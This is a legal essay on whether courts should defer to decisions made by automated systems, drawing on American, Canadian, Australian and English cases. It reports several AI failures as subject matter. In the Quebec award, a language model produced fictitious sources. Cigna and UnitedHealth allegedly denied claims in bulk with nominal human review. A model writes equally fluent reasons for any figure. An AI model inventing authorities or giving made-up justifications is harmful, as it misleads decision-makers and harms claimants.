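The main argument of *Thin Rationality Review* concerns agencies that lack the time or information to find the best answer. Many American lawyers regard *State Farm*, the seat-belt case, as the beginning of strict review. Gersen and Vermeule counted 64 cases since the 1982 term in which the Supreme Court decided whether an agency had acted arbitrarily, and the agencies lost five. Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge that the sample is not random, because the Court chooses which cases to hear, and that agencies have done somewhat less well in the appeal court that handles many such challenges. But they conclude that *Baltimore Gas* is more typical of the Court's approach than *State Farm*.

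Gersen and Vermeule would require an agency to have reasons, but would accept reasons for deciding without a full answer. (They call these "second-order reasons", a broader use of the term than for reasons to trust a system.) Their clearest example is the flat-tailed horned lizard. The law required the Secretary of the Interior to decide whether the species was threatened, but there was no reliable count of the lizards. The evidence could not show whether the population was viable, so a court that insisted on proof would have had to reject either decision. The legal duty to decide was a good reason to pick one. Gersen and Vermeule argue that if judges demand more, an agency will either lose repeatedly or make up an explanation.

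An agency may also have good reason to act before it has studied everything, to settle for an option that is good enough, or to avoid a large risk. Suppose one policy would save 10,000 lives, give or take 9,000, and another would save 9,999, give or take one. Choosing the second is rational, even though its expected benefit is one life lower.

These reasons can justify using an automated system. Suppose the home-care body receives 12,000 claims a year and each takes an official three hours. Its 16 officials each have 1,500 hours a year for this work, so they can decide 8,000 claims, and the queue grows by 4,000 a year. A model could decide all 12,000 immediately. Even if it were slightly less accurate than the officials, many claimants would be better off with a prompt award than with a perfect one a year later. The body need not prove that its model is the best possible, and it could rationally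 choose one with a higher average error if that model made fewer very large mistakes.

If courts review such choices too strictly, an agency that expects to lose may sensibly leave work undone rather than use an automated tool. The Knight Institute essay points out that people can sue an American agency for using a flawed tool, but generally cannot sue it for doing nothing unless a statute sets a deadline. It gives the example of reports on the harmful effects of drugs, chemicals and pesticides, which agencies lacked the staff to analyse properly. Apart from an early trial at the FDA, none of the agencies responsible was exploring AI to help screen these reports.

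These grounds support deference to the decision to use a model, but they do not necessarily justify deference to each award. The Secretary had no evidence that favoured either answer about the lizards, but the home-care file has evidence about the falls and the daughter's visits, and an official could read it in an afternoon. A long queue is a reason to decide the claim quickly, but it does not support awarding 22 hours rather than 28.

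Gersen and Vermeule could rightly reply that time is as scarce as information and that a body with too few officials cannot read every file, but the body needs to read only the files of claimants who object. If half of the 12,000 claimants asked an official to look again, reviewing those 6,000 files would take 18,000 of the 16 officials' 24,000 hours. The backlog therefore justifies starting with the model's figure, but not making it final for someone who objects.

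Saving money does not by itself justify a decision. Gersen and Vermeule accept that some decisions fail even their lenient test, and cite *Judulang v Holder* (2011). Joel Judulang faced deportation after many years in the United States. Whether he could ask to stay depended on how closely the wording of one list in the immigration statute matched the wording of another, which had nothing to do with whether he deserved to stay. The government argued that this method saved time and money, but the Supreme Court replied that if cheapness were a sufficient defence, officials could decide such cases by flipping coins.

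### Submission and respect

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus distinguished in 1997 between "deference as submission" and "deference as respect". As Daly explains it, judges who take the first approach defer because an authority, such as a statute, requires it. Judges who take the second want a reason to defer and a reasoned basis for upholding the decision. Daly finds both attitudes in *Vavilov*. A Canadian court starts from reasonableness review because the legislature gave the decision to an administrative body, but the body must then demonstrate its expertise for the court to accept the result.

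A court could submit to an automated system if a legislature made the system's figure conclusive. The court would then have to accept the figure, subject to any constitutional limits, without knowing how the system worked. Because this obligation would come only from the statute, a court could submit in the same way to a table of random numbers if a statute validly required it. Its submission would therefore not show whether the system's figure deserved to be believed.

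Respect requires a judge to consider the reasons for a decision. She can do that for the home-care body's points table if the body has recorded why falls are worth 10 hours, but not for a score given without reasons. A language model's page of reasons is a harder case, because she can read it carefully and may find it persuasive.

Whether the case for deference extends to automated systems depends largely on whether the reasons must be the ones the body acted on. The Supreme Court of Canada adopted Dyzenhaus's idea in *Dunsmuir* and called for respectful attention to the reasons a body offered or could have offered. If reasons it could have offered are enough, a language model can nearly always provide some, as it did for both 21 hours and 27. *Vavilov* is stricter and generally holds a body to the reasons it gave.

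Those reasons are also evidence of a body's expertise. An official who explains clearly why two falls last winter matter more than evening visits shows that she has read the file and understands the subject. The language model wrote equally fluent pages for 27 hours and for 8, so its fluency does not show that it chose the right number. The judge may still find 27 hours defensible, but she would be relying on her own reading of the file, not on any expertise demonstrated in the reasons.

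The body could instead earn respect by explaining how it built, tested and supervised the model. The Knight Institute essay doubts that American law encourages this. When agencies make rules, courts generally ask them to defend the result but seldom ask how they developed the model behind it, including whom they consulted and why they preferred one set of data. An agency that writes careful internal procedures may expose itself to lawsuits if it departs from them. One that publishes an incomprehensible proposal may get fewer comments and face fewer lawsuits, because the groups most likely to object cannot afford the experts they would need. Courts that defer to such an agency do so even though it has not justified itself.

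The home-care body's record of why it accepted the six-hour deduction, by contrast, shows that people who know the work considered the question the legislature gave them. That gives a judge a ground for respect in Dyzenhaus's sense, even if the judge thinks three hours would be fairer.

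## Whether there must be an accountable human decision-maker

The argument for deference assumes both that the outcome is defensible and that someone accountable made the choice. When an automated system produces the award, a court may have to ask whether there is a decision in law at all, whether the authorised person made it, and whether anyone can answer for it. These questions can have different answers. For example, a legislature can declare that a computer's output is the minister's decision even if the minister could never explain it.

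### A letter that was not a decision

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, was late with four years of tax returns. By November 2014 he owed about A$1,157,000, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest, and an officer, Mr Celantano, discussed the debt with both men. Pintarich wanted the terms in writing so that he could borrow the money. He then received a letter stating that the office would accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, about A$318,000 less than the balance on his last statement, and that this "payout figure" included interest. He showed the letter to his bank, got a loan and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

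Celantano had not meant to waive the interest. He had typed some details into a template, and a computer system had generated the letter and sent it from another office. He never read it and could not explain how the sentence about interest got there. He also wrongly believed he had no authority to cancel so large a sum.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them nevertheless held that the tax office had made no decision about the interest. They relied on an earlier refugee case, which described making a decision as reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an act that makes it final. The tax office had sent a letter, but nobody there had reached a conclusion. The two judges accepted that this might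 seem unfair and thought such cases would be rare. In October 2018 the High Court of Australia refused permission to appeal because it thought the appeal too unlikely to succeed (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

Justice Kerr dissented. Government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, and he thought that the expectation of a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the result for a decision. Celantano had been doing his job. In Kerr's view, he was like an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it, and signs it without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter because of what its officer had privately intended, nobody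 could rely on official letters. (Kerr did accept that some official-looking documents are not decisions, such as a tax demand from a dog catcher.)

Kerr's test is fairer to the person who receives the letter. Pintarich could not have known what Celantano had thought about, whereas the tax office could, and it looked for that evidence only because the letter had turned out to be expensive. But the majority's test bears more directly on deference, because a court that defers is respecting somebody's judgment, and nobody had formed a judgment on this question. A court could combine the two tests by treating an automated letter as a decision, so that it binds the body that sent it and the recipient can challenge it, while refusing to defer to it.

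*Pintarich* concerned a template that misreported an officer's intentions, not a system designed to make decisions. The majority also conceded that their description might not fit every kind of case. They discussed a council that received two applications to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council decided to refuse one application when it granted the other, even if no one thought about the refusal separately. A public body could similarly argue that its officials did their thinking in advance, when they approved the system's rules. That argument is plausible for the home-care body's points table if someone there decided that falls were worth 10 hours, but less plausible for a learned model whose weights nobody has examined.

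### Officers who decide with software

Canadian courts have mostly avoided the issue by finding that an officer made the decision. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an officer at Canada's embassy in Turkey refused a work permit to a man who planned to start an elevator and escalator business. According to Torkin Manes, the officer found his revenue projections speculative and noted that the company had not obtained the right licences. The applicant objected that artificial intelligence in the Chinook software had produced the refusal. The judge replied that "the Decision was made by a Visa Officer and not by software", although he accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input.

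Even that may overstate Chinook's role. The immigration department says it is a Microsoft Excel-based tool that displays information from the department's files in a more convenient form, and denies that it makes or recommends decisions. *Haghshenas* is therefore weak authority on systems that do recommend an outcome.

Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, applied to study management in Canada. She had run a production business until the pandemic halted it, and she explained in some detail how the course would help her start again. An officer refused the application because the officer saw no logical progression from Mehrara's career to the course and doubted that Mehrara would go home afterwards. Justice Battista of the Federal Court of Canada set the refusal aside in *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) because the officer had not explained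 why she preferred her own conclusion to Mehrara's evidence.

This was an ordinary failure of reasoning, and Mehrara won without proving anything about Chinook. Part of the software gives officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt to the applicant. Battista nonetheless found it speculative to claim that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion.

Mehrara had also asked for the material that Chinook generated, including the officer's working notes and any "risk indicators". These are warnings that another tool derives from patterns in past applications, such as those that involved fraud. Battista held that Mehrara did not need either. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. The working notes were evidence of the officer's thoughts, and Battista called such evidence "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all"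 to a review of the officer's reasons.

The Australian majority, by contrast, treated an officer's thoughts as decisive. The two rulings are compatible because the Australian judges were asking whether anyone had made a decision, while the court in Battista accepted that an officer had and reviewed the reasons she gave. Together, though, they create a difficulty for claimants, because a court that presumes an officer considered the file and treats evidence of her thinking as barely relevant will seldom discover that she let the software decide.

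At the end of each day, the department deleted everything Chinook had generated. Battista warned that this might not be "best practice", particularly where a file contained risk indicators. Administrative Law Matters concludes from the ruling that a public body need not tell the court more about its software unless its reasons suggest that the software made the decision unreasonable or unfair. The blog advises critics of such tools to use access-to-information requests and campaign for new legislation instead.

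Other rulings have come a little closer to finding fault with Chinook. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes a 2023 refusal that consisted largely of stock phrases, apparently from the software. The judge set the decision aside because the reasons were illogical, though he said that stock phrases were not improper in themselves. In another case that year, he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application. Courts can therefore catch an officer who relies on software and writes poor reasons, but it is much harder to catch one who relies on it just as heavily and has a language model write good reasons.

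### Delegation and the *Carltona* rule

A person who receives a power from a statute must normally exercise it herself, because the legislature chose her to do so. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), a statute allowed the Secretary of Agriculture, after a full hearing, to set the prices that agents charged at the Kansas City stockyards. The US Supreme Court said that his assistants could sift and analyse the evidence, but that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that he had to consider it himself. When the case came back in 1941, the Court made this duty hard to enforce by disapproving of lawyers questioning the Secretary about how he had considered the evidence, because judges should not probe an official's mental processes.

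English law more readily allows officials to decide on behalf of ministers. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food manufacturer objected that a civil servant, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition its factory during the war. Lord Greene, who later gave the leading judgment in *Wednesbury*, said that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all in person. The law therefore treats a decision made by an official under a minister's authority as the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision, and would also have to answer for giving important work to an official too junior to do it competently.

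Parliament can exclude the rule that lets others in a department exercise a minister's powers on the minister's behalf. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. The law had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally, but a junior minister had made it.

Part of Lord Greene's reasoning in *Carltona* extends easily to software. A minister can answer to Parliament for choosing a bad program, just as he can for choosing a bad official. But the reasoning also assumes that an official has considered the matter on the minister's behalf. The rule covers an official who reads a system's recommendation and makes up her own mind. If the output goes straight to the claimant, no official has made a decision that the law can treat as the minister's.

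The Quebec case mentioned earlier, *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), shows how a court may find out that the appointed person did not decide. A company that ran a care home claimed about C$1.2 million from a health authority for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late because the company's agreement with the authority required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, and the company gave notice nearly three years after the authority had refused to pay. Justice Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court found that every source supporting the arbitrator's own reasoning (an article, three court judgments and another arbitrator's award) was fictitious. He concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to check the result. He annulled the award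 and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

The arbitrator's answer may well have been defensible. Sheehan rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, and noted that Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement in a construction case. The award still failed because people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect him to decide the case himself.

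But this was a private arbitration, and a Quebec court cannot set aside an arbitrator's award for being wrong or even unreasonable. It can do so only for a few listed defects, such as a failure to follow the agreed procedure. Sheehan said a public body's reasonable decision might survive such a breach on judicial review, but left the question open. The health authority had cited *Haghshenas* in support of the award, and he distinguished that case because an officer had made the decision. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, no earlier case is known in which a state court annulled an AI-drafted award, and the ruling does not forbid arbitrators to use AI.

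The invented citations proved that the arbitrator had not checked them, but not that he had left the decision to a machine. He could have concluded for himself that a claim three years late must fail, and asked a language model only for supporting cases. Sheehan inferred on the balance of probabilities that he had delegated the decision. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* suggests that when reasons contain such signs, a court could make the decision-maker explain how he used the model and disclose his prompts. If a better model had cited real cases, the court would have had no reason to ask.

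### Statutes that treat a computer's decision as an official's

Some statutes deal with these problems. Kerr's example was Australia's Business Names Registration Act, which treats a computer program's decision as the decision of a government agency. Australia's Migration Act treats some decisions made by computer programs as the minister's. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions that belong to the Secretary of State if one of his officials is responsible for its operation.

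These provisions greatly help claimants. If a statute makes the output the minister's decision, the government cannot argue, as the Australian tax office did, that nobody made a decision. The claimant knows whom to take to court, can use any right of appeal against the minister's decisions, and can get an order requiring the minister to decide again.

Laws that make an official responsible for a computer's operation do not guarantee that anyone can explain its decisions. The official may be an engineer whose job is to keep the computer running. The Migration Act goes further and lets the minister substitute a more favourable decision if the program was not functioning correctly. That would help an applicant if the program had misread her date of birth. It might not help if a learned model had refused her for no reason that anyone could find, since the model could be functioning as its developers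 intended.

A statute of this kind does not necessarily require a court to defer to the output as it would to the minister's own judgment. In Perry's account of deference, the court gives weight to a public body's judgment because it is evidence that the decision was right. Legally attributing the output to the minister does not by itself supply that evidence. The legislature could instead order courts to accept the output whatever its merits, which would be deference as submission, but a court should not read a provision about computers that way unless its words are clear.

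### Whether people correct a system's errors

Many public bodies have an official approve an automated system's output before it goes out. The official really makes the decision only if she would notice a wrong output and change it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

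Even people trained to use AI can miss its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six invented cases to diagnose, with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors averaged 73% and the others 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. All of the doctors had been taught how to use AI and were free to ignore the advice. The sample is small, and a diagnosis differs from a welfare claim, but a busy official with less training is unlikely to do better.

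Officials may not trust algorithms more than they trust people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found that they were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The test took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to police childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants warier than usual. The result also doesn't show whether the civil servants relied too heavily on both kinds of advice.

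The best evidence for human oversight comes from a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania whose risk tool had displayed some wrong scores because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. They had other information about the family, so they had grounds for doubting the score.

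An overseer seems most useful when she has information the system lacks and the power to act on it. Australia's home-care assessors interview the older person but cannot change the funding level. An official who sees only a score and an "approve" button has the power to act but no basis for doubting the score.

A court cannot judge how well officials oversee a model by counting how often they change its results. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. An official who changes 50 results, correcting 10 errors but introducing 40 new ones, leaves 80 errors. An official who changes only 10 results, all of them wrong, leaves 40. To find out which official reduces errors, the public body would have to check a sample of their decisions independently.

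Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. It also concludes that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems and then blame front-line staff for the results. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show that the proposed oversight works before relying on it.

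### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can properly answer for what a learned model does. The best-known version of this argument, Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control well enough. The developers of a learning system do not write the rules it ends up following, and its operators cannot predict how it will treat a new case, so Matthias concludes that neither group has enough control to be fairly blamed. If the home-care model cuts a man's hours and he falls while alone, the developers, the officials and the head of the body may all have taken reasonable care.

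People may then blame whoever is closest to the decision. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. An assessor who has to sign off a funding level she is not allowed to change is in this position, because she can still be held accountable for the decision.

The usual reply is that the institution is accountable, whether or not any individual is to blame. Judicial review already works this way. A court quashes an unlawful refusal even if every official acted carefully, and the claimants in *Johnson* did not have to identify who had failed to account for weekends when designing universal credit. The law could also make whoever chooses to use an unpredictable system liable for its mistakes, as the owner of a dangerous animal often is for the harm it causes.

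The New York ruling of May 2026, on grants that officials had terminated with ChatGPT's help, illustrates this reply because the government could not disown the classifications. The ruling does not settle how much deference a court owes an agency that relies on a language model.

Matthias's argument is mainly about blame, and the reply answers it well enough for purposes such as compensation. But deference requires accountability, which the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines as a relationship in which someone has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose consequences. An institution can accept the consequences of a decision it cannot explain. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci 2021) treats the loss of public accountability as separate from the loss of anyone to blame.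 Public accountability is lost when officials cannot account for decisions they reached with systems they do not understand.

### A refusal that nobody can explain

Suppose the home-care body also has a fund for adapting bathrooms, with enough money for half the applicants. The statute requires it to help those who would benefit most. A learned model ranks the applicants, and software sends the letters without any official seeing the files. The home-care claimant gets a refusal. She was near the middle of the ranking, and either decision would have been defensible on her file. No one at the agency knows why the model placed her just below the cutoff.

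Suppose a public body uses a model to refuse a woman's application. In Australia, if no statute treats the model's output as the body's decision, the majority's test in *Pintarich* suggests that her application is still undecided. She could then ask a court to order the body to decide it. In England, the body could not rely on *Carltona*, because no official has considered her case. If such a statute exists, the refusal counts as the body's decision, and the remaining question is whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

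The head of the body bears some responsibility for the decision. She can appear before a parliamentary committee, replace the model, pay compensation or ask an official to read the file. But she cannot tell the claimant why the applicant ranked just above got the money. If the body had drawn lots among the applicants near the line, she could have explained that their cases were too close to separate and that each had an equal chance. The claimant could then have argued, for example, that the statute did not permit a lottery or that her need was plainly greater than another applicant's. The claimant has less to dispute in the model's ranking, even though it looks more rational than a lottery.

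The head of the body chose to rank applicants with a model. A court could defer to that choice if she had good reasons for it, such as a long backlog and test results that showed how well the model's rankings matched later benefit. But neither she nor anyone else with the authority to do so chose between this claimant and the next one. The fourth premise therefore fails for the refusal itself, even though the body is responsible for the refusal and would have to comply with any court order.

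The body could fix this and keep using the model. If an official with the power to depart from the ranking read the claimant's file, decided that others would benefit more and explained why, the refusal would be her decision, even though it matched the model's output. She would do better to read the file before seeing the ranking, because the doctors in Pakistan show how easily a wrong suggestion can mislead someone who is free to reject it.

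## Private decisions that courts already review deferentially

A statute gives the home-care body its power to decide. Insurers and employers often hold similar powers under documents they wrote themselves, and courts defer to many of their decisions too. Courts usually reason that the person affected agreed to let the company decide, which is hard to maintain if she did not know that software would do it.

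### Employer health plans in the United States

Many Americans get health coverage through an employer's benefit plan, which the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs. An administrator, often an insurance company, decides whether the plan will pay for a treatment.

The rule on reviewing these decisions comes from *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co v Bruch* (1989). Firestone had sold five plants as going concerns. Workers who kept their jobs under the new owner claimed severance pay, and Firestone refused because it did not regard the sale as a "reduction in work force". The US Supreme Court applied principles from trust law, under which judges defer to a trustee only if the trust's terms give her discretion. If a benefit plan does not give its administrator discretion, the court reviews a denial for correctness, which American lawyers call "de novo" review. If the plan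 does, the court reviews the denial only for abuse of discretion, a rule restated in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Cross Motions for Judgment*. One clause in the plan can therefore determine how closely a judge reviews a denial, which gave employers and insurers an obvious reason to include it.

Even then, the deference has limits. Your ERISA Watch's *Fourth Circuit Sets New Rule for Interpreting QDROs* (2025) reports an appeal about a type of state court order used to divide a pension in a divorce. The judges did not defer to the plan administrator's reading of the order, because the administrator's expertise was in plan terms, not court orders.

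An insurer that both decides claims and pays them saves money by denying them. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co v Glenn* (2008), MetLife had encouraged Wanda Glenn, a Sears employee with a heart condition, to tell the Social Security Administration that she could not work. MetLife benefited financially when the agency agreed, but then found, in deciding her claim itself, that she could do a desk job. The Supreme Court said that judges should still defer to an insurer in this position but should weigh the conflict of interest as one factor, which can tip a close case. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less if it keeps its claims staff apart from its finance staff or penalises mistakes whichever side they favour. Glenn won, partly because MetLife had emphasised one medical report that supported its decision and played down others.

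The last of those safeguards matters for software because a model can become more biased even as it becomes more accurate. Suppose a model decides 1,000 claims, wrongly refusing 90 and wrongly paying 10, so it is 90% accurate. If the insurer finds and fixes only the ten wrong payments, accuracy rises to 91%, but every remaining error saves the insurer money. Under *Glenn*, a judge should count this one-sided correction against the insurer, even though accuracy rose.

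### Cigna's batch denials

In *Kisting-Leung v Cigna*, members of health plans are suing over a process called PxDx. According to their complaint, PxDx flags treatments that do not match pre-set criteria, and Cigna's doctors then reject the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. That would make PxDx a simple rule-based system. The complaint alleges that doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which comes to about 100 hours in total.

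Those figures come from the news organisation ProPublica, and no court has found them to be true. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes Cigna calling the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory". In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) even denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The main ruling so far is the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The complaint alleged that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Cigna replied that it had kept the promise because its doctors were the ones using the PxDx algorithm. Judge Dale Drozd assumed without deciding that the plans gave Cigna discretion to interpret them, but he still rejected its interpretation.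 He reasoned that reading the plan to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with its plain words and was therefore an abuse of discretion.

Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if the facts they allege were true. He interpreted the promise, but he did not find that Cigna's doctors had merely pushed a button. He resolved one factual dispute, in Cigna's favor. Cigna's medical officer swore that patients receive a separate letter whenever PxDx leads to a denial, and that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, had no such letter. Those three produced no evidence to the contrary, so they could not sue over PxDx.

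Drozd also dismissed every claim for the unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the treatments. The surviving claims, for breach of fiduciary duty and violation of California's unfair competition law, concern how Cigna processes insurance claims. An order to change the process would help future patients, but it would not by itself pay for anyone's past treatment.

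The case is still some way from a final judgment. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, names only two remaining plaintiffs and mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

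### UnitedHealth's promise of physicians

*Estate of Lokken v UnitedHealth* concerns Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to the federal health insurance that mainly covers older Americans. The *Firestone* rule does not govern these policies, but this dispute is also about a promise that people would make the decisions. UnitedHealth's contracts stated that its clinical staff and physicians "make decisions on the health care services you receive".

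According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. The program compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care she will need after a serious illness or injury. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict to decide claims. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that the allegations were unfounded and that medical directors make the decisions (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

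The complaint's best-known allegation is that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which social media posts have misread as a "90% error rate". *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, points out that only about 0.2% of patients allegedly appealed. Of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, with nothing known about the other 9,980. The patients who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. The newsletter also describes internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days. If that is right, it is more damaging than the reversals, because a physician with a target that narrow has little room to disagree with the projection.

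Patients normally have to complete four stages of appeal before they can sue, and none of these plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them in February 2025. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid any claim that came close to the final stage, so that almost no case could reach a court. He had to accept these allegations as true in deciding the motion. He held that federal law displaced most of the claims. The two that survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, required him only to look at the insurance documents.

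Since then, the parties have mostly fought over evidence. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the court refused UnitedHealth's request to start with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Minnesota Says UnitedHealth Must Produce AI Details* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the program. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the deadlines for expert evidence and class certification. UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) on 4 September. As of that filing, the court had not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

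Private claimants may learn more about a system in this way than people who challenge a public body, as the visa applicant did in *Mehrara*. Cigna has already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages.

### If the plan promised a doctor

Cigna's best answer would be that doctors exercised medical judgment earlier, when they approved the criteria. A former chief medical officer helped develop PxDx, and doctors might have good reasons to decide in advance that a certain test is unnecessary for a certain diagnosis. That answer may be enough for some claims. But Cigna's guidelines count a transvaginal ultrasound as medically necessary for monitoring a woman at increased risk of ovarian cancer, and her risk may be apparent only from her file, so a doctor who approved the criteria years ago has not judged whether she needs the test.

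A company could also argue that the plan gives discretion to the administrator as a whole, and that the administrator may organise its work as it chooses. That argument is good where a plan doesn't specify who decides. But in *Sanford v Harvard Industries* (2001), a US federal appeals court held that a decision gets no deference if someone other than the body named in the plan made it. If software denies a claim that the plan reserves for a medical director, a judge could apply the same rule and review the denial de novo.

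The patient might still lose. A judge who decides the question for herself may agree that the ultrasound was unnecessary, or may send the claim back for a doctor to read the file. If the doctor then denies the claim with reasons, and the plan grants discretion, the court will defer to the second denial even though it did not defer to the first. UnitedHealth's promise is looser than the one Cigna allegedly made, because it mentions "clinical services staff" as well as physicians. A nurse who checked the program's estimate against the patient's condition, and could change it, might satisfy that promise.

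### Contractual discretion in England

English courts review some private decisions for rationality. The leading case is *Braganza v BP Shipping Ltd* (2015). Renford Braganza, the chief engineer of an oil tanker, disappeared from his ship in the mid-Atlantic one night in 2009. His contract entitled his family to a payment if he died in service, unless "in the opinion of the Company or its insurers" his own wilful act had caused his death. An internal inquiry team thought suicide was the most likely explanation. BP adopted that view and refused to pay his widow.

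The Supreme Court ruled for her by three votes to two. Lady Hale said that when a contract lets one party make a decision affecting both, an implied term limits that power. She took the limits from the public-law test in *Wednesbury*, so a court can examine the company's reasoning as well as the result. She said courts should be alert because the party with the power usually has a conflict of interest. She also expected more of an employer than of a party to an ordinary commercial contract.

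BP lost because its reasoning was flawed. Suicide is improbable, so a conclusion that someone killed himself needs cogent evidence. The inquiry's purpose was to improve safety at sea, and nobody had told its members to apply that standard. The manager who decided on the payment accepted their conclusion without asking whether the evidence was strong enough for this different purpose. The dissenting judges thought BP had investigated carefully and reached a view that was open to it.

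An employer that adopts a model's score could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a bank's contracts promise staff a discretionary bonus, and the bank sets bonuses with a model that its human resources department built to predict who will resign. A low score might be accurate for that purpose but be a poor measure of how well someone has worked. To comply with *Braganza*, the bank would need to know which factors the model uses, check that it suits this decision, and look for better evidence before acting on a damaging finding such as misconduct. Proving that the model is accurate on average would not be enough to answer a challenge.

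Lenders have more latitude. In *Paragon Finance v Nash* (2001), borrowers complained that their lender had kept its variable mortgage rates far above its competitors'. The Court of Appeal held that a lender must not set rates dishonestly, for an improper purpose, arbitrarily, or in a way that no reasonable lender would. It found that this lender had raised its rates for genuine commercial reasons. A lender that uses a model to set each customer's rate should therefore be able to identify the commercial purpose of a particular increase. The duty arises from an existing contract, so it does not protect a first-time applicant rejected by a model, though other laws may.

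An English court normally decides for itself whether an insurance policy covers a loss, and gives the insurer's view no special weight. *Braganza* matters where the policy leaves something to the insurer's opinion, such as whether a claimant is fit to work. In a 2013 harassment case, Lord Sumption described rationality as a minimum standard for a person's "mental processes". If an insurer's model refuses a claim and no employee considers it, the insurer has arguably never formed the opinion that the policy requires. The claimant would then have a simpler complaint than irrationality.

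American and English courts apply similar tests but start from opposite defaults. Under *Firestone*, a judge reviews the decision for correctness unless a clause grants discretion, in which case the review is more deferential. In *Braganza*, the clause made the company's opinion decisive, and the implied term gave the widow some protection against it. If English judges refused to apply that term to automated decisions, people would have less protection against a model's decision than against a manager's, unless the judges also held that a model's output is not an opinion.

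### Whether anyone agreed to the system's judgment

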